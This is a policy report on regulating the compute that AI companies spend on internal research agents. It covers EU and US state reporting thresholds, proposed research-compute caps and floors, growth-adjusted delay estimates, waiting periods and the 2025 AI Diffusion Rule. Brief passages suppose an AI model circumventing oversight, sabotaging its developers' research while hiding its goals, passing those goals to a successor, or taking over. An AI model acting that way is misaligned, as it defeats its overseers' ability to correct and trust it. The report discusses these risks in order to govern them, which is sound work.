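A full declaration requires job logs, conversion ratios and an auditor, which is too much to demand of every university or start-up with a rack of AI chips. A reporting threshold exempts these small users. Companies above the threshold must report, but unlike a cap, it doesn't limit what they may do. The EU's AI Act and the three American state laws on frontier AI all base their thresholds on the computing power that goes into a single model, so a company's research agents can run for any number of hours without triggering them.

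### What a threshold can measure

A threshold on a training run suits legislators because developers plan such runs in advance and can estimate the total compute before they start. But a company can use AI research agents for years without doing a large training run of its own.

A threshold on a company's *fleet* requires only a chip count. Epoch AI's median estimates put each of the five largest developers above 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a threshold of 100,000 would include them all. It would also include companies that use their chips only to serve customers, and it would miss a smaller company that uses all its chips to run agents.

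Regulators can also set a threshold on the combined peak speed of a *cluster*, a group of connected chips in one place. Inspectors can check this speed without knowing who uses the chips or for what. A company can stay below the threshold by spreading its chips over several sites. Doing so would slow a large training run but hardly affect agents, because separate agents seldom need fast links to one another.

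The chip-hours that a company gives to research agents are the measure closest to what most proponents worry about. But a company has to classify its chip-hours by use before it knows whether it must report them, and a regulator can't tell whether a company that doesn't report is below the threshold or ignoring it. Two thresholds could solve this. Every company with a chip fleet above a certain size would keep logs, and those whose logs show enough research-agent hours would publish a full declaration.

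The threshold for agents would have to be low. A thousand OpenAI researchers would use 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents to run agents, according to the earlier rough estimate from the company's spending figures. A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.36 million H100-equivalent hours over two weeks, is only 1% of the example developer's fleet.

### What counts in the European Union

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the AI Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding force. The Commission generally considers a model "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The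 provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this second threshold or learning that it will.

Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including some inference. If a company generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. It may leave out evaluations that serve only to diagnose the model, and exploratory research that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans".

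That last exemption fits research agents badly. The agent described earlier used 2 chip-hours and started a test run that used 640. If an employee reads the results and adopts the new method, none of the 642 chip-hours counts toward the next model. If the agent adopts the method itself and starts the next training run, no human has learnt the lesson, and the general rule arguably covers all 642. The guidelines date from July 2025 and don't address this case. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that on 16 November the AI Office, which enforces these rules, briefed the Act's advisory forum on the automation of AI research.

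It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. A model that maintains the code of a commercial chatbot might qualify as essential. The case is weaker for a model that only tests research ideas. The 10²⁵ threshold counts only the computing used to train a model, so running it later as an agent doesn't add to the total.

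The threshold may also change. In February, LexisNexis reported that the Commission planned to review it in 2026 (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Enforcement has already started, with the AI Office sending its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

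### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations for one model. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Practice attempts in reinforcement learning therefore probably count, although they are technically inference. The bill does not list the hours that research agents spend preparing the run. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which have trained or started training such a model and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

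SB 53 addresses the risks of internal use. A large developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk. Neither duty requires it to report how much computing power it uses, so the example developer would not have to disclose the 221.8 million H100-equivalent hours it spends on research every two weeks.

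New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds and the same summaries of internal risk. From January 2027, large developers must also file a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not their chips. Section 1429 is more useful for compute accounting because it allows the responsible office to consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office might be able to use this power to require compute declarations without a new statute, though a developer could challenge that interpretation in court.

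Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats these thresholds and adds an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits and the safety frameworks become mandatory only in January 2028. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the developer follows its own framework, and may see all materials reasonably necessary to do so. The auditor would therefore have a reason to inspect the logs if the framework limited research compute, but otherwise may never examine them.

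| Law | Threshold for one model | Does internal research inference count toward it? | What large developers or providers report about internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Yes for private training data; unclear for agents that apply their own findings | No regular figure for chip-hours |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Only as part of training, such as reinforcement learning | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
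| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California, with audits from 2028 |

### The cluster reports of Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a reporting threshold for computing clusters. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its location and computing power. Until the department set its own definition, this requirement covered machines in a single data center, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The order also required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the threshold could perform that many in about 12 days at peak speed.

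The order didn't specify the bit length of an operation. By Nvidia's figures for dense calculations, reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s with 8-bit numbers or 101,000 with 16-bit numbers. At the sparse 8-bit speed, 25,300 would be enough.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No federal requirement appears to have directly replaced the cluster report. The three states adopted the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models but not its threshold for clusters.

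### Seven principles for counting

Laws that use compute thresholds need rules on what to add up. Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier propose seven principles in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that a developer spends on developing a model.
2. Leave out what others spent on open resources that the developer obtained for free.
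3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not also improve capabilities.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The first principle would bring in much of the inference that current laws leave out. The paper defines development to include curating data, building the software around a model and testing it, but not human labor. A company's total would therefore rise if agents replaced engineers in writing training code, even if the work stayed the same, because the agents' inference would count. The paper leaves open whether to count basic research that later feeds into a model, which is much of what research agents do. A declaration for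 the whole company avoids that question because it doesn't require assigning the research to a particular model.

The EU's method is narrower because the Commission lets providers leave out recomputation. The training run described earlier therefore stays at 10²⁵ operations and does not exceed the threshold. Under the first principle, which counts recomputation, the same run is a third above the threshold.

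The second principle matters for companies whose agents run on a free, open-weight model. They could leave out the computing that somebody else used to train the model, but they would have to count the computing their own agents use. The paper suggests an exception for a developer's own recent releases, for example those from the past six months, whose training would still count. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model and keep developing it with the count reset to zero.

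Separate thresholds for cost and compute would help when a company buys inference from another provider. The buyer knows exactly what it paid but often can't find out how many chip-hours its agents used. In that case, the fourth principle allows it to estimate the chip-hours.

For the seventh principle, the paper suggests revisions every three or six months. Under SB 53, by contrast, California's Department of Technology must assess new evidence and developments by January 2027 and every year after that, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill.

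### Sixteen chips in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft agreement on superintelligence mentioned earlier comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race toward such systems. The draft sets by far the lowest cluster threshold, at 16 H100-equivalents. States would have to keep every larger cluster in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

The threshold is so low because the draft also restricts fairly small training runs. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and place those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Sixteen H100s averaging half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster just below the threshold could not finish a banned run in any useful time. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000, so the rule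 would affect almost no private individuals.

The calculation is about training, but small clusters can still run many agents. Measured by TPP, 16 H100-equivalents are about four GB300s, which can serve roughly 230 coding agents at once on the Artificial Analysis test described earlier.

### A company with 50,000 H100-equivalents of agents

A second hypothetical company has never trained a large model. It downloads an open-weight model, leaves it unchanged, and runs research agents on 50,000 H100-equivalents all year. The agents look for better training methods, which the company plans to sell to developers. Their inference alone takes 438 million H100-equivalent hours a year, all of which counts as *internal research inference*.

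| Rule or proposal | Would the company have to report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | It has neither developed a model nor put one on the market |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | It has not trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Executive Order 14110, now revoked | Just below the threshold at one site, using dense 8-bit speed | Its peak is 0.99 × 10²⁰ operations per second |
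| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, through the state that hosts it | Its fleet is more than 3,000 times the threshold |
| Fleet threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents | No | It has half that number |
| Agent threshold of 3.36 million hours in two weeks | Yes | Its agents use 16.8 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that in New York, companies that only use or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. The state's power to add reporting requirements would probably not let it cover these companies, because that power is for implementing an act written for frontier developers.

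Fine-tuning the model would not necessarily change the outcome. In the EU, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and even then its duties depend on whether it puts the model on the market. California and New York count the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use for training. If the company trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would still be exempt from the summaries of internal risk as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million. A research company funded by investors could stay below that for years.

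Lawmakers could not fix this by lowering the training threshold, because the company's own training total is zero. Counting the agents' operations toward the threshold would give erratic results, because the same chips running for the same hours can perform very different numbers of operations. The Commission's formula for estimating operations from hardware multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reach. At peak speed, the company's chips would perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If they generated text for one user at a time, at about 0.3% of peak, the total would be roughly 10²⁵. At 10% of peak, it would be 3 × 10²⁶, three times the American threshold.

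A fleet threshold of 25,000 H100-equivalents would cover the company without these calculations. If the company rents its chips, the regulator could identify it from cloud providers' customer lists even if it never came forward.

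## Setting a cap on research compute

A cap limits how much computing power a company may use for research, while a floor requires it to use at least a certain amount for something else. The AI Futures Project proposed both between August and November 2026, with quite different numbers.

### A 15% cap and a 70% floor

Dean and Larsen work with a cap of 15% of a company's compute for all research, including inference by research agents and the experiments they start. Three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had suggested two minimums instead. A company would have to use perhaps 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work, and publish the code and results of the safety work. That would leave 5% for everything else.

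| Illustrative arithmetic for the example developer (million H100-equivalent hours in two weeks) | Before any limit | 15% cap | Floors of 70% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer serving | 63.8 | Any amount | At least 235.2 |
| Safety research | 13.4 | Any amount | At least 84.0, all published |
| Research compute | 221.8 | At most 50.4 | At most 16.8, shared with idle time and all other uses |

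This company could not meet the floors as written, because its idle time alone comes to 23.5 million hours. A regulator would have to apply them only to the hours in use. That would leave 15.6 million hours for everything else, and safety classifiers already use 13.4 million of those. Unless the classifiers count as customer serving, unpublished research would almost entirely stop.

A cap lets the company choose whether to use the chips it takes away from research to serve more customers, do more safety research, or rent them to somebody else. Under a 70% floor, however, the example developer would have to find customers for 3.7 times as much inference as it now sells, probably by cutting prices. The public would get more use out of existing models, but the company would be tempted to count doubtful work as serving customers.

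Lifland and colleagues don't expect to get the percentages right at first. They want the government to measure the capabilities of frontier models, including unreleased ones, and to raise or lower the floors according to the results. Lifland later called a limit unconditional if it stays the same whatever happens, and conditional if it depends on a risk assessment or a capability test. Floors with occasional adjustments fall somewhere in between.

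Both proposals take most of the compute away from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the compute for extra safety research should come from customers instead. In Gan's economic model, a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe, with limits on how much it can reduce customers' services and how long it can delay new capabilities. Taking compute from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, whereas taking it from capabilities research does, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

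In the baseline case, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Extra safety research, concentrated early on and using compute diverted from customers, reduces it to 51%. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. This supports a minimum level of safety research without a cap. However, supporters of a cap usually want a long delay, and the regulator in Gan's model can't delay any capability for long, which limits what cutting research could achieve.

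### The estimate of a one-year delay

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

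The estimate assumes that companies comply from January and keep complying while progress accelerates and the reward for cheating grows. It also assumes that an intelligence explosion is coming. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines whether improvements in software could cause one even if compute and human labor stayed fixed. Both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it gets out of each unit of compute would have to improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that the first probably is improving fast enough and that the second is on the borderline. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations.

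A cap would slow AI research even if no explosion is coming. In that case, the one-year figure would mean little, and it would be more useful to know how much the cap slows research.

### Greenblatt's formula

Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research has proposed a simple formula for this, which he describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's own model. It appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

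**research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Labor is how fast the staff effectively work, including any help from AI, and compute is the computing power used for experiments. If both double, research progresses twice as fast. Doubling labor alone makes it 1.46 times as fast, because the staff then have more ideas than they have compute to test.

For the example developer, a cap of 15% cuts research compute from 66% of the fleet to 15%, or 0.227 times the former amount. If labor stays the same, progress falls to about 51% of its former rate (0.227^0.45). If labor falls in the same proportion as compute, progress falls to about 23%, because the exponents add up to 1.

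Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a wide range somewhat plausible:

| Exponents for labor and compute | Rate of progress if labor is unchanged | Rate if labor falls in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 64% | 23% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 51% | 23% |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 35% | 23% |

He also expects the formula to fail for very large changes, and he wrote it with increases in mind. If experiments and researchers are harder to substitute for each other than the formula implies, a large cut in compute would slow research more than the middle column suggests.

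The cap would leave labor unchanged if people did all the research, but the hours of research agents count toward it. Suppose that agents take up 6 (an invented figure) of the example developer's 66 percentage points. To keep all its agents, the company would have to cut experiments and training from 60 points to 9. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would then progress at 43% of the former rate, not 51%.

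The other case, in which labor falls in proportion, describes a company whose agents do nearly all the research and which cuts its agents as much as its experiments. Even for such a company, 23% is probably too low. Greenblatt points out that multiplying the number of workers helps much less than multiplying everyone's speed. Cutting the number of workers should likewise hurt much less than slowing everyone down, because a company that switches off three quarters of its agents can drop the least promising projects first, and the remaining agents still work at full speed. If effective labor falls only with the square root of the number of agents, which is another assumption, research continues at 34% of its former rate.

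It seems reasonable to guess that a company that relies on both people and agents would slow to between a third and a half of its former rate. That slowdown is large, but much smaller than the cut in compute.

Some evidence suggests that it could be smaller still. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. He concluded that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation much. But his analysis covers the compute needed for a single innovation. A company under a 15% cap would still have enough compute for any one of these projects, but it couldn't run as many at the same time. Since researchers don't know in advance which ideas will work, testing fewer at once should still slow them down.

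### METR's assessment and Tadepalli's reply

The best evidence on how AI is changing research inside a company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

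The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

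METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. It also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

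The 80% figure seems to support limiting research agents rather than compute in general. On 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) argued the opposite in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Suppose AI doubles what each researcher gets done. By Greenblatt's formula, research speeds up only 1.46 times if the compute for experiments stays the same. But researchers with twice as many ideas can make good use of twice as many experiments, so the company has a strong incentive to double that compute too, which would make research twice as fast. On a log scale, labor contributes 55% of that increase and compute 45%.

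If METR's 80% includes the effects of both AI assistance and additional research compute, AI assistance accounts for 0.80 × 0.55 = 44% of the acceleration and additional research compute for 36%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half, and that this favors rules that restrict research compute. METR's finding about training compute does not contradict him, because experiments and training are separate uses of compute.

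The argument depends on whether Anthropic could expand its research compute as fast as its researchers' productivity grew. Chips are scarce, and every chip used for experiments is unavailable for customers or a training run. If research compute grew more slowly than productivity, AI's share is larger. A record of the growth of Anthropic's research compute over the past two years would help settle the question, but nobody has published one.

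If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could attribute the whole 80% to AI. A regulator doesn't need to resolve this dispute about causes, because a cap would have blocked the additional experiments in either case, while better agents would still have made the researchers more productive.

If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, a cap that halved its rate of progress would return it to roughly its pace in 2024 and most of 2025.

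### Limiting only the agents

A government concerned mainly about agents might cap *internal research inference* and leave experiments uncapped. This would affect far fewer chips. In the invented case above, agents use 6% of the fleet. Cutting their share by the same 77% as before would reduce it to 1.4%, and the company could use the other 4.6 percentage points for experiments.

If agents do nearly all the research, Greenblatt's formula gives 46% of the former rate when labor falls in proportion to the number of agents, and 69% when it falls in proportion to the square root of that number. The 46% is slightly lower than the 51% from capping all research compute at 15% with labor unchanged, even though the government would have restricted less than a tenth as many chips.

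The small number of chips is also the weakness of such a cap. Dean and Larsen hope for an audit error of about 6%, which, as a share of the fleet, is as much as all the agents use. The company could also have each remaining agent start larger experiments, or make its agents more efficient. If people still do most of the research, losing agents would slow it much less. A cap on all research compute is harder to get around in these ways because it covers the experiments too.

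A regulator could set a strict limit on research compute and, within it, a generous limit on agents. The limit on agents would matter mainly once agents did so much of the work that companies would rather cut experiments than agents.

### How a growing fleet erodes a share cap

A cap set as a percentage of the company's computing power allows more research every time the company buys chips. The example developer's fleet equals about 1 million H100s, so a 15% cap allows 150,000 H100-equivalents for research. If the fleet grows fourfold in a year, the same 15% allows 600,000. Before the cap, research used 660,000. The cap allows that much again once the fleet has grown by a factor of 66/15 = 4.4, which at the same growth rate takes log(4.4) / log(4) = 1.07 years, or about 13 months.

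The company would still do less research than it would have without a cap, because the compute in an uncapped 66% share would have grown too. But at that point it would have as much research compute as on the day the cap began, along with better algorithms. As long as its staff and the growth of its fleet hold up, it would be at most about 13 months behind where it would have been. At fourfold growth, Dean and Larsen's estimate of one year is close to the longest delay that a 15% share cap could cause for this company.

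The fourfold rate is Epoch AI's figure for growth in compute spending. A company's fleet can grow faster than its spending as computing gets cheaper, or slower if the company pays for capacity in advance. Anthropic's spending has grown almost as fast as Epoch AI's rate, at about 3.6-fold a year. It rose from $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024 to $17.9 billion a year in the first half of 2026, although the two figures don't cover quite the same costs.

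Estimates of actual computing capacity vary more:

| Annual growth of the fleet | Where the rate comes from | Months until research regains its old level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's compute, September 2025 | 23 |
| 2.6-fold | World 8-bit capacity, according to Li | 19 |
| 4-fold | Epoch AI's figure for spending | 13 |
| 4.5-fold | OpenAI's chips during 2025, estimated from electrical power | 12 |

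The last row describes a single exceptional year. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want returns before they commit hundreds of billions more. Fourfold growth is therefore a reasonable assumption for 2027 but doubtful for later years. With slower growth, a share cap would last longer.

Research projects may also need more compute over time. Barnett found that the compute required for the more demanding innovations doubled every year. If that continues, a fleet that grows fourfold each year could only double the number of such projects it runs each year, and that number would take about 26 months to return to its old level.

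A cap on research's share of the fleet allows more research compute as the fleet grows, but a cap on the absolute amount does not. This makes a large difference for training, since Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs and two thirds to better algorithms. Under a share cap, training runs shrink once and then grow again with the fleet. If algorithms improve at 51% of their former rate and training compute grows as before, overall progress is 2/3 × 51% + 1/3 = 68% of the former rate. Under a fixed cap, training compute stops growing, so overall progress is 2/3 × 51% = 34% of the former rate.

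*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports this distinction with a model of the time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, the time horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving one halves the other. A share cap reduces the level of research compute once but leaves its growth rate unchanged. The model's stated assumptions exclude an explosion driven by software alone, which is what worries many supporters of a cap.

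Fixed limits raise a problem of fairness between companies. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, a limit of 150,000 H100-equivalents each would have allowed OpenAI to use 9% of its computing power for research and SpaceXAI 24%. Companies with fewer than 150,000 could have used everything for research. A cap of 15% of each company's computing power would have allowed OpenAI about 261,000 H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI 92,000, which preserves the larger company's advantage.

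Fixed amounts are also harder to check as fleets grow. After a year of fourfold growth, the example developer's cap of 150,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 4% of its fleet. An audit error of 6% of the fleet would then be 240,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the cap. A regulator could start with a share and lower it on a published schedule, for example from 15% to 8% after a year. This would slow the erosion and give companies time to plan, but auditors would have to become more accurate every year.

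### Waiting periods instead of caps

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute. He discusses such blocks mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments, in which a company may not use a model internally until the risk is acceptable. A block applies only to the model that might do harm, and the company can have it lifted by making the model safer, whereas a cap slows safe and dangerous projects equally.

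Blocking internal use also addresses a danger that a cap leaves in place. Under a 15% cap, the company's newest model may still write the code for its successor, with fewer chips. If that model has goals its developers don't know about, it could sabotage their research or pass those goals on to the successor. Lifland and colleagues make this argument for their nine-month waiting period.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) compare a cap with rules that allow only models that have reached a certain age, or are below a certain capability, to do AI research. They find caps "similarly good or slightly better", but think the difference is small enough that supporters should push for whichever is more feasible. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two approaches, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more long-term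 benefits.

Faster progress affects the two measures in opposite ways. When models improve slowly, a three-month-old model is nearly as useful as the newest, so a three-month wait restricts a company little. During an intelligence explosion, three months could separate a competent assistant from a system that outperforms every human researcher, so the same wait would restrict the company much more. A share cap is most restrictive on the day it begins and loosens as the company adds chips.

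The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several limits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives medians from wide distributions for the waiting periods that Amodei proposed or adopted:

| Limit | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
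| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delay to the later milestone is longer because each new generation of models adds another wait. The 60-to-90-day estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement of a model. By the same modeling, postponing one main training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

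These figures make the cap's one-year delay look much larger, but they all come from the group that designed the cap, and the one-year estimate covers the whole intelligence explosion. Someone who favors waiting periods might use a longer wait in the comparison, such as nine months, which would probably have a far larger effect than 60 days.

Amodei, like Hubinger, would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but expects constant disputes because the science of risk assessment is immature. A 15% cap can be applied without judging whether a model is safe, but someone has to decide which jobs are research, and companies will dispute that too.

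### Leicht's political objections

Leicht supports preparing to slow AI development, but doubts that most of the available methods would work today. He groups the methods into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before they continue, and direct limits on the speed of progress. He thinks a lasting system would need all three kinds, introduced in sequence.

Leicht attributes the current popularity of compute limits to how easy they are to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has suggested that Meta might shift compute from research to inference. Leicht notes that a cynic would see this as convenient for a company that is better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs. A uniform cap raises the same concern, because it takes the most from the companies that are best at turning compute into research. Companies that agree to a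 limit because it barely restricts them may stop supporting it once it does.

Leicht also worries about how slowing down sounds outside the industry. Until someone defines it, opponents can accuse supporters of wanting a complete halt, and supporters can promise benefits their methods wouldn't deliver. He expects politicians to act anyway once they are alarmed. If no careful design is ready, they may shut down a laboratory, ban new models or order companies to use all their compute for customers. On this view, even a flawed cap is worth developing in advance, because the likely alternative is cruder.

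### The case against any slowdown

Some critics, including Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself. If they are right, a cap would delay better medicines and cheaper software to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. METR's findings make this view less plausible than it was when Naam wrote in September. But faster progress on well-specified tasks does not show that progress will keep accelerating, and Tadepalli's simulations put the odds at about even.

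Others accept the danger but think stopping would make matters worse. Amodei, who favors limits on speed, rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. The concern about authoritarian states also applies to a strict cap if only one country adopts it. Lifland disagrees about safety and thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

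Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States can slow down and give up part of its lead in AI research speed without falling behind China. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. Slowing down might also sacrifice less progress than it seems, since accidents with rogue agents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

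However, a 15% cap would more than erase a single American laboratory's lead over its Chinese rival. Suppose both laboratories devote 66% of their compute to research. If only the American one cuts its share to 15%, its research compute falls from 3.5 times its rival's to 0.8 times. A cap of about 19% would keep the two level. American companies together have nine times China's compute, so 15% of their total would still be 1.35 times China's entire supply. But those companies compete and don't share their results, while a Chinese government could pool its chips.

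Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. Chinese developers train some of their models on the outputs of American ones and may steal American methods, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and on whether American companies use the extra time to secure their models against theft.

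How much a cap would hurt the public also depends on how developers use the chips it frees from research. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a 20% limit, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. People would wait longer for better models, but they could use the existing ones far more, and probably at lower prices.

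## The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule as a compute budget for countries

Caps on research compute are still proposals, but a US regulation has already set compute allocations for countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule limited how much AI computing power most countries could import from 2025 to 2027.

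BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nobody therefore had to comply with the allocations, but the text is detailed enough to analyze how they would have worked. The allocations were set in TPP and covered chips for any purpose, without separating research from serving customers.

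### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, then eased or tightened that requirement by destination.

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Favored | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Local companies could generally import without a license or a limit |
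| Middle | All other countries, for example Brazil, India, Israel and Poland | A fixed allocation for each country, with separate ones for approved companies |
| Restricted | Macau, China, Russia, Iran and 19 others | BIS would normally refuse a license |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the full list of restricted countries, which predated the rule. A buyer's country group also depended on where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters, so a Chinese firm could not escape the restrictions by buying through a German subsidiary.

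The rule required buyers in favored countries to certify that they would not rent out the chips to companies from outside those countries for training the largest models. It defined these as models with unpublished weights that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### The allocation and the exception for small orders

Each middle country could have 790 million TPP for the whole period, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. If the country's government gave the United States security assurances, BIS could raise the allocation by up to 100%.

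The allocation applied to chips installed in a country, so chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Chips exported before 2025 never counted. BIS planned to track the total by adding up the TPP on the licenses it had approved. Because a company could distort this total by obtaining licenses for chips it never bought, BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited licenses to one year. It would normally approve applications until the country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that.

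Any company outside the restricted group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The limit covered purchases from all sellers combined and applied to the ultimate parent company, so ordering through subsidiaries did not raise it. Buyers had to certify that they were within the limit, and exporters had to notify BIS of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

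The conversions depend heavily on the chip:

| Allowance | Million TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
| Middle country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 21,900 | 13,200 |
| The same with security assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 | 43,900 | 26,300 |

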